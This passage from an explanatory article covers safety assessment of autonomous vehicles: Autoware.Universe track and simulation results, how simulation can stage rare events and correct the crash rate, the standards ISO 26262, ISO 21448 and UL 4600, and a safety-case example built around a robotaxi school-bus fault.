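Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in simulation and at the University of Michigan's test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations. A trial on public roads could have led to the same conclusion, but people would have been hurt.

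Measuring a good system this way is harder, because most simulated miles are uneventful. Testers can reduce the miles needed by making dangerous events more common, then adjusting the crash rate to match how often those events really happen. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car once every 5,000 miles, and the system hits one in 1,000 of these pedestrians. Ordinary simulation would produce one such crash every 5 million miles. If the simulator stages the event every mile, there is one crash every 1,000 miles, and the tester divides that crash rate by 5,000.

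The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the figure of 5,000. If pedestrians really step out ten times as often as assumed, the true crash rate is ten times as high. The simulated pedestrians must also move like real ones, and the simulated sensors must fail as real ones do. Simulation is more reliable for finding faults or comparing two versions of the software than for predicting how many people a fleet will injure.

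### When nothing is broken

In many of the failures above, every component worked as designed. The sensors and computers in the Cruise car were working, and Waymo's software drove past school buses because of its priorities. Traditional safety engineering, which the standard ISO 26262 sets out for cars, deals mainly with faults such as a broken sensor or a crashed computer.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by inadequacies in the intended design or by foreseeable misuse. It sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the designers know about them. Engineers first look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a person pushing a bicycle, that could turn a weakness in the design into a hazard. They then change the design or restrict where the vehicle may drive. Testing and monitoring should gradually reduce the number of dangerous situations that nobody has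 thought of.

No test can prove that this last group is empty. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, therefore requires the company to make a safety case. This is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists hazards and mistakes that the argument must address, and requires the company to keep checking its claims once the vehicles are in use. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests.

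One claim about school buses might be that a robotaxi stays stopped until the bus's lights go off. Evidence for this could include simulated encounters and track tests, and the check in service would be to count early departures per thousand encounters. The first known event, on 22 September 2025, would have contradicted the claim three days before the first citation. The company would then have had to investigate without waiting for a collision to appear in the crash statistics.

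A safety case can still be wrong, since the company writes it and may leave out an important hazard. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment, but an assessor can only judge the claims and evidence the company provides. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide when its system is ready for the road, but this process did not prevent the release of software with the school-bus fault. Regulators could make safety cases more useful by requiring companies to publish the main claims and the in-service measurements that test them.
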